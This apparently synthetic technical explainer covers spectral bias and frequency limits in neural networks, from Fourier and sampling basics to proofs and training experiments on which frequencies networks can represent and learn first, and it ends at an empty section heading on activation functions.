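# Frequency signatures and the limits of what neural networks represent

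## Frequency, sampling and three meanings of "cannot represent"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Some networks produce images, speech or music. When researchers split this output into its component frequencies, they often find regular flaws, such as too little energy in the finest detail or narrow spikes at evenly spaced frequencies (spectral peaks). People who write that a network "cannot represent" some frequency may mean that no network of the same design could avoid the flaw, that longer training would have removed it, or that training never penalised the error. The difference matters in practice because a flaw that follows from the design will recur in every network built the same way, so an investigator could use it to check where a picture came from, whereas one that follows from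 the training objective may be gone in the next release.

### Fourier transform and power spectrum

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. For a recording, or a row of pixels, with N values x(0) to x(N−1), the textbook chapter *Fourier Theorems for the DFT* gives the discrete version as

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πi·nk/N), summed over n from 0 to N−1.

The exponential stands for a wave that completes k cycles over the length of the signal. The formula multiplies the signal by this wave, value by value, and adds the products, which reinforce one another if the signal contains such a wave and cancel otherwise. The result X(k) is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle, the phase, gives the position of its crests. For example, eight samples of a cosine that completes one cycle are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. Their transform is 4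 at k = 1 and k = 7, and zero everywhere else. The value at k = 7 is a mirror image of the one at k = 1, for a reason explained below in the discussion of sampling.

The power spectrum is the squared size of X(k) at each frequency. An image has waves running in every direction, so its spectrum is a two-dimensional map, which researchers commonly average over all directions to get a single curve. As Batterman and Woodward explain in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation between pairs of pixels at a given separation. These correlations help determine whether two pixels belong to the same object, but they aren't enough to determine whether that object is a dog or a cat. Because the power spectrum discards phase, two very different pictures can share the same one, so a match between the spectra of real and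 generated images is weak evidence that the images are alike in other respects.

Photographs of the ordinary world have a characteristic spectrum. Batterman and Woodward go back to work of the 1990s by Ruderman and Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park and found that power at frequency k follows

S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19,

where A is a constant for the overall contrast. Each doubling of the frequency divides the power by about 3.5. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured an exponent close to 2 on another photographic collection, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies.

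Ruderman explains the power law in the spectrum with a model in which cardboard cut-outs of many sizes, each painted a single random grey, fall onto a plane and partly cover one another. Brightness is constant inside a cut-out and jumps at its border. If the sizes of the cut-outs follow a power law, the mixture of smooth areas and jumps looks statistically the same at every magnification, which produces the power law in the spectrum. When Ruderman reduced every photograph to pure black and white, η moved only from 0.19 to 0.20. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the finding to papers of 1987 and calls it remarkably robust, though it holds for varied collections taken in aggregate. A single real photograph of a brick wall or a clear sky can depart from it substantially.

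The power law also implies that little of an image's variation lies in its highest frequencies. An image 256 pixels wide holds waves of up to 128 cycles across its width. If the exponent is exactly 2, the number of distinct waves at frequency k grows in proportion to k while the power of each falls as 1/k², so every doubling of frequency contributes the same amount of variation. The last tenth of the range, from about 115 to 128 cycles, then carries only about 2 per cent of the total, and a generator could omit it entirely with few viewers objecting.

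### Layers, filters and kinds of network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, usually applies a fixed activation function to each sum, and passes the results on. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. Without activation functions, each output of the network would be a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers the network had.

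In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small filter that slides along the signal, and each output value is a weighted sum of neighbouring inputs. This operation is called convolution. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) state in *Spectral methods* that convolving two functions multiplies their Fourier transforms, so the filter multiplies each frequency component of the signal by a fixed factor. For example, a filter that averages each value with the one before it leaves a constant signal unchanged and removes a signal that alternates between +1 and −1, because each average is zero. At the frequency halfway between these two, it keeps half of the power.

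A convolution can strengthen, weaken or erase a frequency but cannot create one that its input lacks. If the filter's spectrum is zero at some frequency, the output never contains that frequency, whatever the input. New frequencies have to come from activation functions or from steps that change the number of samples. For example, an activation function that squares its input turns a 3 Hz cosine into a constant plus a 6 Hz cosine.

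A classifier takes an image or a sound and returns a label, or a probability for each possible label. A generator produces an image or a sound, typically from random numbers and often a text description. An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses an input x into a shorter code z and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. In the basic form that Shirvani (2026) describes in *Image Generation Models*, training adjusts both networks to minimize the average squared difference between x and x̂. Many current generators produce only the compressed code, which a decoder then turns into pixels or sound, so the decoder's layers are the last to shape the spectrum.

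Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here is the squared difference. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

### Sampling, the Nyquist limit and aliasing

Digital sound and images consist of samples, values taken at regular intervals. *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) proves that if a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, samples taken 1/(2W) seconds apart determine it completely. Intuitively, a signal cannot change to a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency, so samples spaced this closely capture its changes. The proof uses the fact that the samples are the coefficients of a Fourier series for the signal's spectrum, so they determine the spectrum, which determines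 the signal.

The theorem also implies that a sampled signal can carry frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, the Nyquist limit. Compact discs store 44,100 samples a second, so they can only carry frequencies up to 22,050 Hz. In an image, the limit is one cycle every two pixels, with pixels alternating between light and dark.

Sampling turns frequencies above the limit into false lower frequencies, an effect engineers call aliasing. Suppose a device takes 8 samples a second of a 7 Hz cosine. Sample n is cos(2π·7n/8). Since 7n/8 equals n − n/8, and a cosine repeats after every whole cycle, this is the same as cos(2πn/8), a 1 Hz cosine. The samples are the eight numbers listed earlier, and no later processing can determine which of the two waves produced them. Waves of 9, 15 and 17 Hz also give these eight numbers. The general rule, from University of Illinois lecture slides, is that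 at a sampling rate Fs, a cosine of frequency f has the same samples as one of frequency Fs − f. This is why the transform of the 1 Hz cosine had its second entry at k = 7.

Engineers prevent aliasing by filtering out everything above the Nyquist limit before they sample, but networks often omit this step. A layer with a stride of two moves its filter two positions at a time, so it keeps half as many values and halves the limit. Any frequencies the filter leaves above the new limit fold down into the lower range. An activation function can also cause aliasing, without changing the sampling rate. Squaring the 3 Hz cosine produces a 6 Hz wave, but at 8 samples a second the limit is 4 Hz, so the wave appears at 2 Hz.

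### Signal frequency and function frequency

So far "frequency" has meant signal frequency, which is how fast brightness varies across an image or pressure varies in a sound. The literature on training also uses the word for function frequency, which is how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) separate the two in *Frequency Principle*. An image of constant brightness has only the lowest signal frequency, zero, and a sharp edge adds high ones. Their example of function frequency is a classifier that sorts handwritten digits into zeros and ones. Its input is a list of 784 pixel values, one point in a space of 784 dimensions, and its output is a single number. If the function it computes has strong high frequencies, a small change to one pixel can flip the answer.

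Function frequency can be low when image frequency is high, and the reverse. A network that reports only the average brightness of a picture is a very smooth function, so it has low function frequency even when the picture is a fine chequerboard. A network that changed its answer several times as a blank grey card grew slightly lighter would have high function frequency on images with no detail. The two frequencies coincide in the special case of a network that takes a position in the picture as input and outputs the brightness there, because the function is then the image itself.

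The best-known result in this area, spectral bias, concerns function frequency. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit low function frequencies first. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes function frequency from signal frequency but reports the low-to-high order for both. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes misconceptions about the two as widespread, and argues that spectral bias does not imply that networks learn coarse image structure before fine texture. It argues instead that a classifier first picks up the signal frequencies that dominate the statistics of its training set. In collections of photographs these are mostly low, as the power law would lead one to expect, so this explanation and spectral bias predict the same order on most real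 data. Only a data set dominated by fine detail could separate them, so a low-to-high order on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that spectral bias governs image detail.

### Three meanings of "cannot represent"

In the strictest sense, a network cannot represent a signal if no setting of its weights produces it. For example, a generator that outputs 16,000 samples a second cannot produce a 10,000 Hz tone. A fixed filter near the end of a generator also removes a frequency from the output if the filter's spectrum is zero there, unless a later layer puts the frequency back. Similarly, a design that adds energy at certain frequencies under every setting of its weights cannot represent a signal without that energy. Such claims need a proof or something close to one, since a single setting of the weights that produces the signal would refute them. They hold only for a particular architecture,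 and sometimes only for a particular size, so adding a layer may be enough to lift the restriction.

In a second, weaker sense, a network "cannot represent" a function when some setting of its weights would represent it, but training reaches that setting slowly or not at all. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a network learning sin(x) + sin(2x) first comes close to sin(x) alone and learns the second term later, although its architecture allows the full function from the start. More broadly, Belis and colleagues note that very large networks can fit even random labels, yet training finds simple functions. A theorem about what a network could express is therefore weak evidence of what a trained network will do. Evidence for this second meaning has to come from observing training for long enough to distinguish slow learning from a failure to learn.

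The remaining possibility is that training could reach the signal but the loss does not penalise its absence. Shirvani traces the blurred output of early autoencoders to the squared-error loss, which pulls predictions towards an average. Suppose the compressed code does not record whether a pixel in a fine striped pattern is black (0) or white (1), and the two are equally likely. A guess of either 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5, while a guess of 0.5, mid-grey, has an expected error of 0.25. The best prediction under this loss is therefore flat grey, and longer training only brings the output closer to it. The stripes vanish from the spectrum even though the decoder may be able to draw them.

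Experiments can distinguish these three cases by changing one thing at a time. A strict limit remains after retraining with new data or a new loss, and only a change of architecture can shift it. If the network learns a frequency slowly, more training steps or a different optimisation method should help. If training gives the network no incentive to represent the frequency, the loss needs to change.

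The last two are harder to separate than this suggests. By Parseval's theorem, the squared error summed over pixels equals, up to a constant factor, the squared error summed over frequencies. Leaving out the last tenth of a 256-pixel image's spectrum therefore adds an error equal to only about 2 per cent of the image's variation. The loss penalises this gap so weakly that the network learns the missing detail slowly. If a researcher then reweights the loss to emphasise high frequencies and the tail recovers, we cannot tell from the recovery alone whether the new loss created an incentive or strengthened an existing one. The incentive already existed if the detail is present at the minimum of the original loss, which training had not yet reached. If the detail is absent there, as with the grey stripes, the original loss would never have produced it.

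## What proofs say about which frequencies a network can hold and learn

### Universal approximation and its price

Neural networks can approximate a wave of any frequency on a bounded region. This follows from the universal approximation theorem, versions of which several mathematicians proved around 1990. The theorem concerns networks with one layer of activation functions between input and output. If the activation function is not a polynomial, such networks can approximate any continuous function, including any wave, to within any tolerance throughout a bounded region. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, credit the result to papers by Cybenko, by Hornik and co-authors, and by Leshno and co-authors.

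With ReLU and a single input x, the unit max(0, x − z) is flat up to the point z and rises in a straight line after it, so its graph has one bend. A weighted sum of such units is a line that bends at chosen points by chosen amounts, and with more bends it can follow a target function f more closely. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (Macià and Nakamura, 2026) shows that the right weight for the unit that bends at z is the second derivative f″(z), which measures how sharply f curves there.

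Representing higher frequencies takes a larger network. A wave with k cycles has k crests and k troughs, so a line made of straight pieces needs about 2k bends to follow it. If each unit supplies one bend, a wave of 100 cycles takes about 200 units. Adding layers can reduce the number of units needed, because the number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with depth. The universal approximation theorem rules out the claim that neural networks in general cannot represent high frequencies. But it doesn't give the size of network needed or guarantee that training will find the weights, so it leaves open what a network of a given size will learn with a given amount of training.

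### How quickly a ReLU network's spectrum falls

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function of the input inside each one. Conversely, any continuous piecewise-linear function can be written as a ReLU network. Rahaman and colleagues use this structure to calculate the Fourier transform of a network with d inputs. They prove that the size of the component at function frequency k falls as k^−(d+1) in almost every direction of the input space. In a few directions, at right angles to the flat boundaries between regions, it can fall as slowly as k^−2.

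The case of one input shows where the k^−2 comes from. The slope of the function changes only at the bends, so its second derivative is zero except for a spike at each bend, whose size is the change in slope. A spike contains every frequency in equal strength, and differentiating a wave of frequency k twice multiplies it by −k². If the slope changes by s₁, …, s_N at the N bends, the transform of the function therefore satisfies

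|f̃(k)| ≤ (|s₁| + … + |s_N|) / k².

If L is the steepest slope anywhere, no single change in slope exceeds 2L, so N changes sum to at most 2NL. Rahaman and colleagues' bound has the same form for any number of inputs. Its numerator is at most the number of linear regions times the steepest slope, and the steepest slope is at most the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. A network therefore needs many regions or large weights to hold strong high-frequency content.

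With more inputs, direction matters. A wave that meets a boundary face-on has the same phase all along the kink, while a wave that meets it at an angle has different phases at different points, whose contributions largely cancel. Each extra dimension of cancellation adds another factor of 1/k. For a digit classifier with 784 pixel values as inputs, the exponent of 1/k is 785 in most directions, so nearly all of the classifier's high-frequency content lies in the exceptional directions.

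The theorem describes only the limit of large k. This matters for networks that map a position in a picture to its brightness, where d = 2 and the two kinds of frequency coincide. The power spectrum of such a ReLU network, the square of its transform, eventually falls at least as fast as k^−4, while that of photographs falls only as about k^−1.8. At high enough frequencies, any such network of fixed size therefore has less energy than the photograph it is fitted to. But a pixel grid cannot represent frequencies above its Nyquist limit. If the network has enough regions, the steep fall starts beyond that limit and does not show in the image, so the theorem does not predict a weak high-frequency tail in any particular network.

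Rahaman and colleagues also use the bound to explain why networks learn high frequencies late in training, as their experiments confirm. Gradient descent enlarges the weights gradually, so the bound on high frequencies also rises gradually. This alone is a weak explanation, because a network's high-frequency components can be much smaller than the bound allows. The researchers also estimate directly how fast gradient descent changes the network's component at frequency k. This speed falls as a power of k, with an exponent between 1 and d that depends on the direction of k. The estimate explains why networks learn high frequencies slowly, but not how long any particular frequency takes.

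### Learning speed as an eigenvalue

The calculation of learning times starts from a single training step. Suppose a network f has to match targets y₁, …, y_n at inputs x₁, …, x_n, the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and r_i = f(x_i) − y_i is the error at input i. Gradient descent moves each weight w by −η Σ_j r_j ∂f(x_j)/∂w, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation this changes the output at x_i by −η Σ_j H_ij r_j, with

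H_ij = Σ_w ∂f(x_i)/∂w · ∂f(x_j)/∂w.

The number H_ij measures how much a correction at x_j changes the network's output at x_i. The matrix H of these numbers is the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that H stays practically constant. Every step therefore multiplies the list of errors by the same matrix, I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix.

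An eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors that H merely rescales, by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns, and each step shrinks the amount of pattern i by the factor 1 − ηλ_i. After t steps the remaining fraction is

(1 − ηλ_i)^t ≈ e^(−ηλ_i t).

Training removes error patterns with large eigenvalues faster than those with small ones. Smooth patterns usually have large eigenvalues because neighbouring inputs have errors of the same sign, so correcting one also helps correct the other. In a rapidly oscillating pattern, neighbouring inputs have errors of opposite sign, so their corrections mostly cancel.

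Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network whose training inputs are evenly spaced around a circle. H_ij then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so multiplying by H is a convolution, which rescales each wave without mixing it with others. The eigenvectors are therefore waves that complete k cycles around the circle. The eigenvalue is 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards and (k²+1)/(π²(k²−1)²) for even k, which is nearly the same when k is large.

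Since eigenvalues fall as k^−2, learning time grows as k², so frequency 50 takes 100 times as long to learn as frequency 5. When training has cut the error at frequency 5 to 5 per cent of its initial size, 97 per cent of the error at frequency 50 remains. A higher learning rate η cannot close this gap because it speeds up both in proportion. If η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the factor 1 − ηλ for the pattern with that eigenvalue falls below −1 and its error grows.

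High frequencies also require more data. For a pure sine wave of frequency k, Basri and colleagues give a bound on the error on unseen inputs that is proportional to k and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. The same guarantee at ten times the frequency therefore requires a hundred times as many examples.

The proof assumes that training adjusts only the first layer, that the loss is the squared error, and that the inputs have length one and lie evenly on a circle or sphere. It also requires a width that grows as the seventh power of the number of training points, which for 1,001 points is on the order of 10²¹ units before any constants. Basri and colleagues trained networks with 4,000 units on 1,001 points and measured learning times that grew as k^1.94, and deeper networks gave exponents of 1.94 and 2.11. The k² law therefore seems to hold far outside the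 conditions of the proof, though only for single waves on a circle. On an ordinary sphere, learning time grows roughly as k³ in both theory and measurement, and the exponent rises with the dimension.

According to Belis and colleagues, the patterns are Fourier waves when the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs and the data is uniform. Otherwise each pattern is a mixture of frequencies, so an eigenvalue no longer corresponds to one frequency, and a given frequency has no single learning speed.

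### Slow frequencies that training does reach

In the kernel account, a network can learn any frequency whose eigenvalue is not exactly zero. Macià and Nakamura prove that all the eigenvalues are positive for a simplified ReLU network on the interval from 0 to 1. They fix the positions of the bends in advance, one for every point of the interval, and train only the weights of the units, together with a constant and a slope. The kernel therefore stays constant without a large-width argument. The eigenvalues shrink towards zero, but the squared error still goes to zero for every target whose square has a finite integral. If the target f has a jump, the output approaches f but the weights do not converge, because the ideal weight f″ does not exist as an ordinary function.

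How slowly a network learns high frequencies depends on the details of the model. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (Dolean, 2026) also studies ReLU units with fixed bends. It cites an earlier proof that the ratio of the fastest learning rate to the slowest grows as the fourth power of the number of units. Doubling the number of bends doubles the highest frequency the model can represent, but makes its slowest component sixteen times slower relative to its fastest. Dolean then multiplies each unit by a window that confines it to a short stretch of the input, which reduces this ratio from 190,000 to 4.5 at the same model size.

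The remedy fails when the loss compares slopes instead of values, as is common in networks that solve physical equations. The windows then leave a large spread, and the order reverses, so the network learns high frequencies first. This happens because taking the slope of a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, which makes errors in fine detail count for more. Dolean fixes this case by changing the optimisation method. The low-to-high order therefore depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser together, and changing one of them can remove or reverse it. These results cover one-dimensional problems and models that are linear in their trained weights, although the benefit for ordinary regression persisted when Dolean also trained the hidden layer.

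The order in which a network learns frequencies also depends on how the data sit in the input space. Rahaman and colleagues show that, for inputs along a curve, a target can oscillate quickly along the curve while varying slowly in the surrounding space. For example, a driver on a road that zigzags up a hillside passes from the left side of the hill to the right many times, but "left or right" is a smooth function of position on the map. A network can therefore learn this function more easily from map positions than from distance travelled.

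### Frequencies that an architecture excludes

The simplest strict limit comes from omitting a constant. Units normally add an adjustable offset, which the literature calls a bias term, to their weighted sum before they apply the activation function. Basri and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, on inputs around a circle, cannot represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards. At the angle θ, a single unit computes a multiple of max(0, cos θ), up to a rotation, and

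max(0, cos θ) = ½ cos θ + ½ |cos θ|.

On the unit circle, a ReLU unit without an offset computes a scaled and rotated copy of max(0, cos θ), which equals ½cos θ + ½|cos θ|. The first part has frequency 1. The second repeats every half turn, so it contains only even frequencies. Rotating a unit shifts the phases of these waves without adding new ones, so no sum of any number of these units contains cos 3θ. Basri and colleagues gave a network of 2,000 such units 51 points from cos 3θ. With random first-layer weights and a trained second layer, it passed through every point using even frequencies alone and was badly wrong in between. Offsets remove the restriction, and the universal approximation theorem assumes them, so the two results do not conflict.

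Input encodings set a limit of a similar kind. Networks that map positions to colours, which researchers call implicit neural representations, learn fine detail slowly in their plain form, so designers first convert the position into a set of sines with chosen frequencies. Yüce, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2021), in *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations*, prove which frequencies can come out. If the encoding has frequencies Ω₁, …, Ω_T and the network has L layers whose activation function is a polynomial of degree K, the output contains only frequencies of the form

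s₁Ω₁ + … + s_TΩ_T, with whole numbers s_t and |s₁| + … + |s_T| ≤ K^(L−1).

Powers and products of waves produce these sums and differences. For example, multiplying a wave of frequency 3 by one of frequency 5 gives frequencies 2 and 8. Every layer repeats the process, so with a polynomial of degree 3, the cap on the sum rises from 9 in a three-layer network to 27 with four layers and 81 with five. The network can vary the strength of the permitted frequencies, within limits, but cannot produce any others.

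Yüce and colleagues demonstrate the gap with an image whose coordinates run from −1 to 1 and an encoding that consists of sin(2πf₀r) and cos(2πf₀r) for each coordinate r. With f₀ = 1, the reconstruction shows several displaced, overlapping copies of the picture, and every second coefficient of its spectrum is zero. This happens because the sine and cosine each have the same value at r and r + 1, so the network receives identical inputs at both places and must return the same colour, however it is trained and however many layers it has. With f₀ = 0.5, the encoding no longer repeats within the image, and the copies vanish.

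This argument does not depend on the activation function, so the repetition would also occur with ReLU, which is not a polynomial. The cap K^(L−1) holds only for polynomial activations. For others, it marks only where the harmonics become weak. In the same experiment, f₀ = 0.5 makes every frequency available, but the picture is blurry because the coefficients of high harmonics are small. Adding more and higher encoding frequencies sharpens it. If they are too high, the network can match every training pixel with a false high frequency and be wrong between the pixels. This is the reverse of ordinary aliasing, in which a high frequency appears as a low one.

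The survey *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) also presents such networks as dictionaries of harmonics, and *Learnable Spectral Activations* (2026) treats designing one as choosing a dictionary. The proof applies to networks that draw a picture from coordinates, whereas most image generators use convolutional layers that build the whole picture at once.

In *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020) point out that theorems about function frequency do not transfer to image generators, where signal frequency matters instead. They study generators trained against a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell real images from generated ones. Their theorem concerns the generator's small filters.

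Consider a filter of 5 × 5 weights in a layer that is 128 values wide and 128 high. Its spectrum has 16,384 entries, but only 25 weights determine them all, so the entries cannot vary independently. Changing the filter's effect at one frequency also changes it at the neighbouring ones. For a filter of width m in a layer of width D, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal calculate the correlation between two diagonally adjacent entries as

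sin²(πm/D) / (m² sin²(π/D)).

With m = 5, this gives 0.23 for a layer 8 values wide, 0.73 for 16, 0.98 for 64 and 0.995 for 128. In a wide layer, the filter can tilt the spectrum gently but cannot isolate a narrow band.

The formula depends on the distance between two frequencies, not on whether they are high or low. To explain a weakness at high frequencies, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal add an argument about the order of layers. A convolutional generator starts from a small grid and enlarges it step by step. Early layers are too coarse to carry fine detail, so only the last, largest layers can shape high frequencies without aliasing. The filters in those layers are also the most constrained. Every layer can shape low frequencies, and several small filters in succession act like one large filter, which gives finer control.

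The dependence within a single filter is a strict limit, but Khayatkhoei and Elgammal call the weakness of the whole generator a hypothesis. Their calculation assumes that the weights are independent random numbers, which stops being true during training. It also treats ReLUs as fixed masks, which is accurate only for small changes in the weights, and it leaves out normalisation layers. Most importantly, the theorem does not rule out any particular image for a generator with many filters.

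Their own experiment suggests that small filters bias a network towards some frequencies without ruling out others. They multiplied alternate pixels of a set of face photographs by −1 in a chequerboard pattern, which swaps low and high frequencies. On a standard distance between real and generated images, where lower is better, the generator StyleGAN2 went from 6 on the original faces to 344 on the altered ones. When they multiplied the generator's own output by the same chequerboard, the distance fell to 7. The filters were as small as before, but the chequerboard shifted the frequencies the generator handled easily to match those in the altered faces. An older generator, PG-GAN, went only from 9 to 23 on the altered faces, so the severity depends on much besides filter size. Layers that enlarge a signal by inserting zeros have a different effect. They copy the spectrum to regularly spaced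 positions, which produces spectral peaks.

### The main directions of variation in the data

Other work attributes the order of learning to the data. The principal components of a data set are the directions in which its examples vary most. In two-pixel images where each pixel has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, these directions are the sum and the difference of the pixels. Scaled to unit length, the sum has variance 1.9 and the difference has variance 0.1. The sum is the low signal frequency and the difference is the high one. A linear model learns how to use each direction at a rate proportional to its variance, so it learns the sum 19 times faster. If the correlation were −0.9, as in pictures full of fine stripes, the model would learn the difference first.

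Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, prove that multi-layer networks without activation functions follow the same rule if their layers are wide. The product of such a network's weight matrices changes during training almost as a single matrix would. How fast the network learns along each principal component depends only on the inputs, not on the labels. They therefore argue that this effect differs from spectral bias, which concerns the frequencies of the learned function and so depends on the labels.

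Photographs have roughly the same statistics at every position, so their principal components are approximately waves, and the variance along each wave is given by the power spectrum. Power falls with frequency k as k^−1.81, so a wave of 50 cycles has about 65 times less variance than one of 5 cycles, and a linear network would learn to use it about 65 times more slowly. The network would therefore learn low frequencies before high ones even without activation functions or a preference for smooth functions.

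Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, extend the idea to networks with activation functions. They take the width to infinity and then the depth, and set the random starting weights at a critical point, where a signal neither dies out too quickly nor becomes scrambled as it passes through the layers. In this limit the kernel H becomes proportional to the table of correlations between the network's responses to different inputs. For inputs of moderate size, these correlations are close to those between the inputs themselves. The network then learns the principal modes of the data set fastest, and spectral bias towards low frequencies is the special case in which those modes are smooth.

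Their example encodes a number x as many sines whose frequencies follow a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. The learning rate at frequency ω is proportional to

e^(−(ω−μ)²/2σ²) + e^(−(ω+μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 0, the network learns low frequencies first, as usual. With μ = 40 and σ = 8, it learns a wave of frequency 40 at more than 100,000 times the rate of a constant, so it learns the oscillation long before the average. A designer can therefore make the network favor any part of the spectrum by changing the encoding.

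Basri and colleagues show that the data cannot fully explain the order in which a network learns frequencies. Points spread evenly around a circle have two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, so all their variance lies at frequency 1. A ReLU network trained on these points learns frequency 2 before 4 and 4 before 8, although the inputs have no variance at any of these frequencies. This order must come from the activation function. The theorem of Combette and colleagues does not cover this network because it assumes bounded, smooth activation functions such as sine. It also assumes fully connected layers and a kernel that stays constant, and most of their numerical tests used sine networks.

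*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence from networks that map one function to another, such as the force on a physical system to the system's response. In a linear version, the learning rates follow the spectrum of the training forces exactly, and the network learns a high frequency slowly to the extent that the forces fail to excite it. In a nonlinear version, the activation functions mix neighbouring frequencies, and the order in which the network learns them depends on the data but no longer on their covariance alone. Hacohen and Weinshall suspect that image classifiers behave similarly, with the principal components determining what is learned early in training and other factors determining it later.

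Of the networks these proofs cover, autoencoders are the most similar to current image generators. Hacohen and Weinshall cite a 2021 proof by Nguyen that two-layer autoencoders with activation functions also learn faster along the principal components if the data follow a Gaussian distribution. If this held for photographs, an autoencoder would learn to rebuild the finest detail last. The argument implies no learning order for a generator that starts from random numbers, because those numbers usually vary equally in every direction.

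## Training experiments: which frequencies are learned first

Proofs about learning speed assume very wide networks, kernels that stay constant, or regularly arranged inputs. Experiments on ordinary networks can test whether low frequencies are still learned before high ones without those assumptions, and what that order depends on. In this section, "frequency" means function frequency unless otherwise noted.

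### Ten sine waves

The best-known experiment is by Rahaman and colleagues. They added ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles on the interval from 0 to 1, gave each a random phase, and sampled the sum at 200 evenly spaced points. The highest frequency is half the Nyquist limit of 100 cycles. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to output the sum at each position, using 80,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight. Every 100 steps, they computed the Fourier transform of the output and divided each component by its amplitude in the target. On average over ten runs, the network fitted the lowest frequency first and the highest last.

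In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at 5 cycles to 1 at 50 cycles. Leaving out the fastest wave added 100 times as much squared error as leaving out the slowest, but the network still fitted the low frequencies first. The kernel account predicts this because each step removes a fixed fraction of an error pattern, so raising a wave's amplitude increases its starting error but not the number of steps needed to reduce that error to 5 per cent of its initial size. The order therefore does not simply follow how much energy the target has at each frequency.

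Rahaman and colleagues also tested how easily small changes to the weights disrupt the learned frequencies. They trained a network on waves of 10 to 50 cycles, shifted all its weights slightly in a random direction, and recomputed its spectrum, repeating this for 100 directions. The high frequencies deteriorated at smaller shifts than the low ones. They conclude that the weight settings that produce high frequencies occupy a small volume in the space of all settings.

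Another test trained the network to fit a single spike, which contains every frequency in equal strength. Adding layers helped the network fit higher frequencies much more than widening the layers did. Capping the size of the weights kept the network from fitting high frequencies within 60,000 steps. This agrees with the bound in the previous section, which rises with the size of the weights. With a tight enough cap, the network cannot represent the high frequencies, however long it trains.

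### Noise in the labels of handwritten digits

Computing a Fourier transform over the 784 pixel values of a digit image is infeasible, so Rahaman and colleagues measured a classifier's frequency bias indirectly. They took two classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained the network on a target of 0 for one class and 1 for the other, plus a wave, sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel values. The wave makes the target oscillate as the image moves away from the all-zero image, and k sets how fast. They then measured the network's error on unseen digits, using labels without the wave.

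Low-frequency noise in the labels lowered the network's best score during training, while high-frequency noise barely affected it. With high-frequency noise, the error on clean labels fell early in training and then rose, because the network learned to tell the digits apart before it learned the noise. In a follow-up, the researchers split the network's output into smooth and rapidly varying patterns over the training images. The output matched the true labels at about step 200, which is also when its error on them was lowest. The network learned the high frequencies if training continued, so stopping early keeps them out of the learned function.

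### Function frequency in image classifiers

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) extended these measurements to modern image classifiers. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 classes. Its first method also adds a wave to the labels. Each training image gets a value S between 0 and 1 that oscillates with the norm of its pixel values (the square root of the sum of their squares). The method takes a share S of the probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all ten classes. If S is 0.5, the correct class gets 0.55 and every other class 0.05. The difference between a network's errors on the clean and altered labels of unseen images measures how far it has learned the wave.

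On CIFAR-10, networks learned slow waves almost immediately and faster ones later. They did not learn the fastest waves within the experiment's 250 epochs (passes through the training images), but longer training might have been enough. Wider networks learned a given wave more easily.

Their second method needs no retraining. It blends one unseen photograph into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and records the classifier's output at each step. The share of the output's spectrum above a fixed frequency threshold indicates how quickly the classifier's answer changes. On CIFAR-10, this share fell during training when both photographs belonged to the same class and rose when they belonged to different classes, so a trained classifier's output changes smoothly between two cats but abruptly between a cat and a truck.

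Networks with higher accuracy had a larger difference between the two kinds of path, whether the higher accuracy came from longer training, a better architecture, more data, altered copies of the training images, or training on the outputs of an earlier network. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that better models have higher frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples of each class. This complicates the account in which training only adds higher frequencies over time, because the function became smoother within a class.

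On ImageNet, the difference between the two kinds of path still grew during training, but the frequency within classes fell for some architectures and rose for others. ResNet50's output changed more quickly within classes whose pictures vary a lot, which may explain why the frequency fell less consistently than on CIFAR-10. The blended pictures are not natural photographs, so this method partly measures the function in regions that real inputs never reach.

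### Changing the activation function

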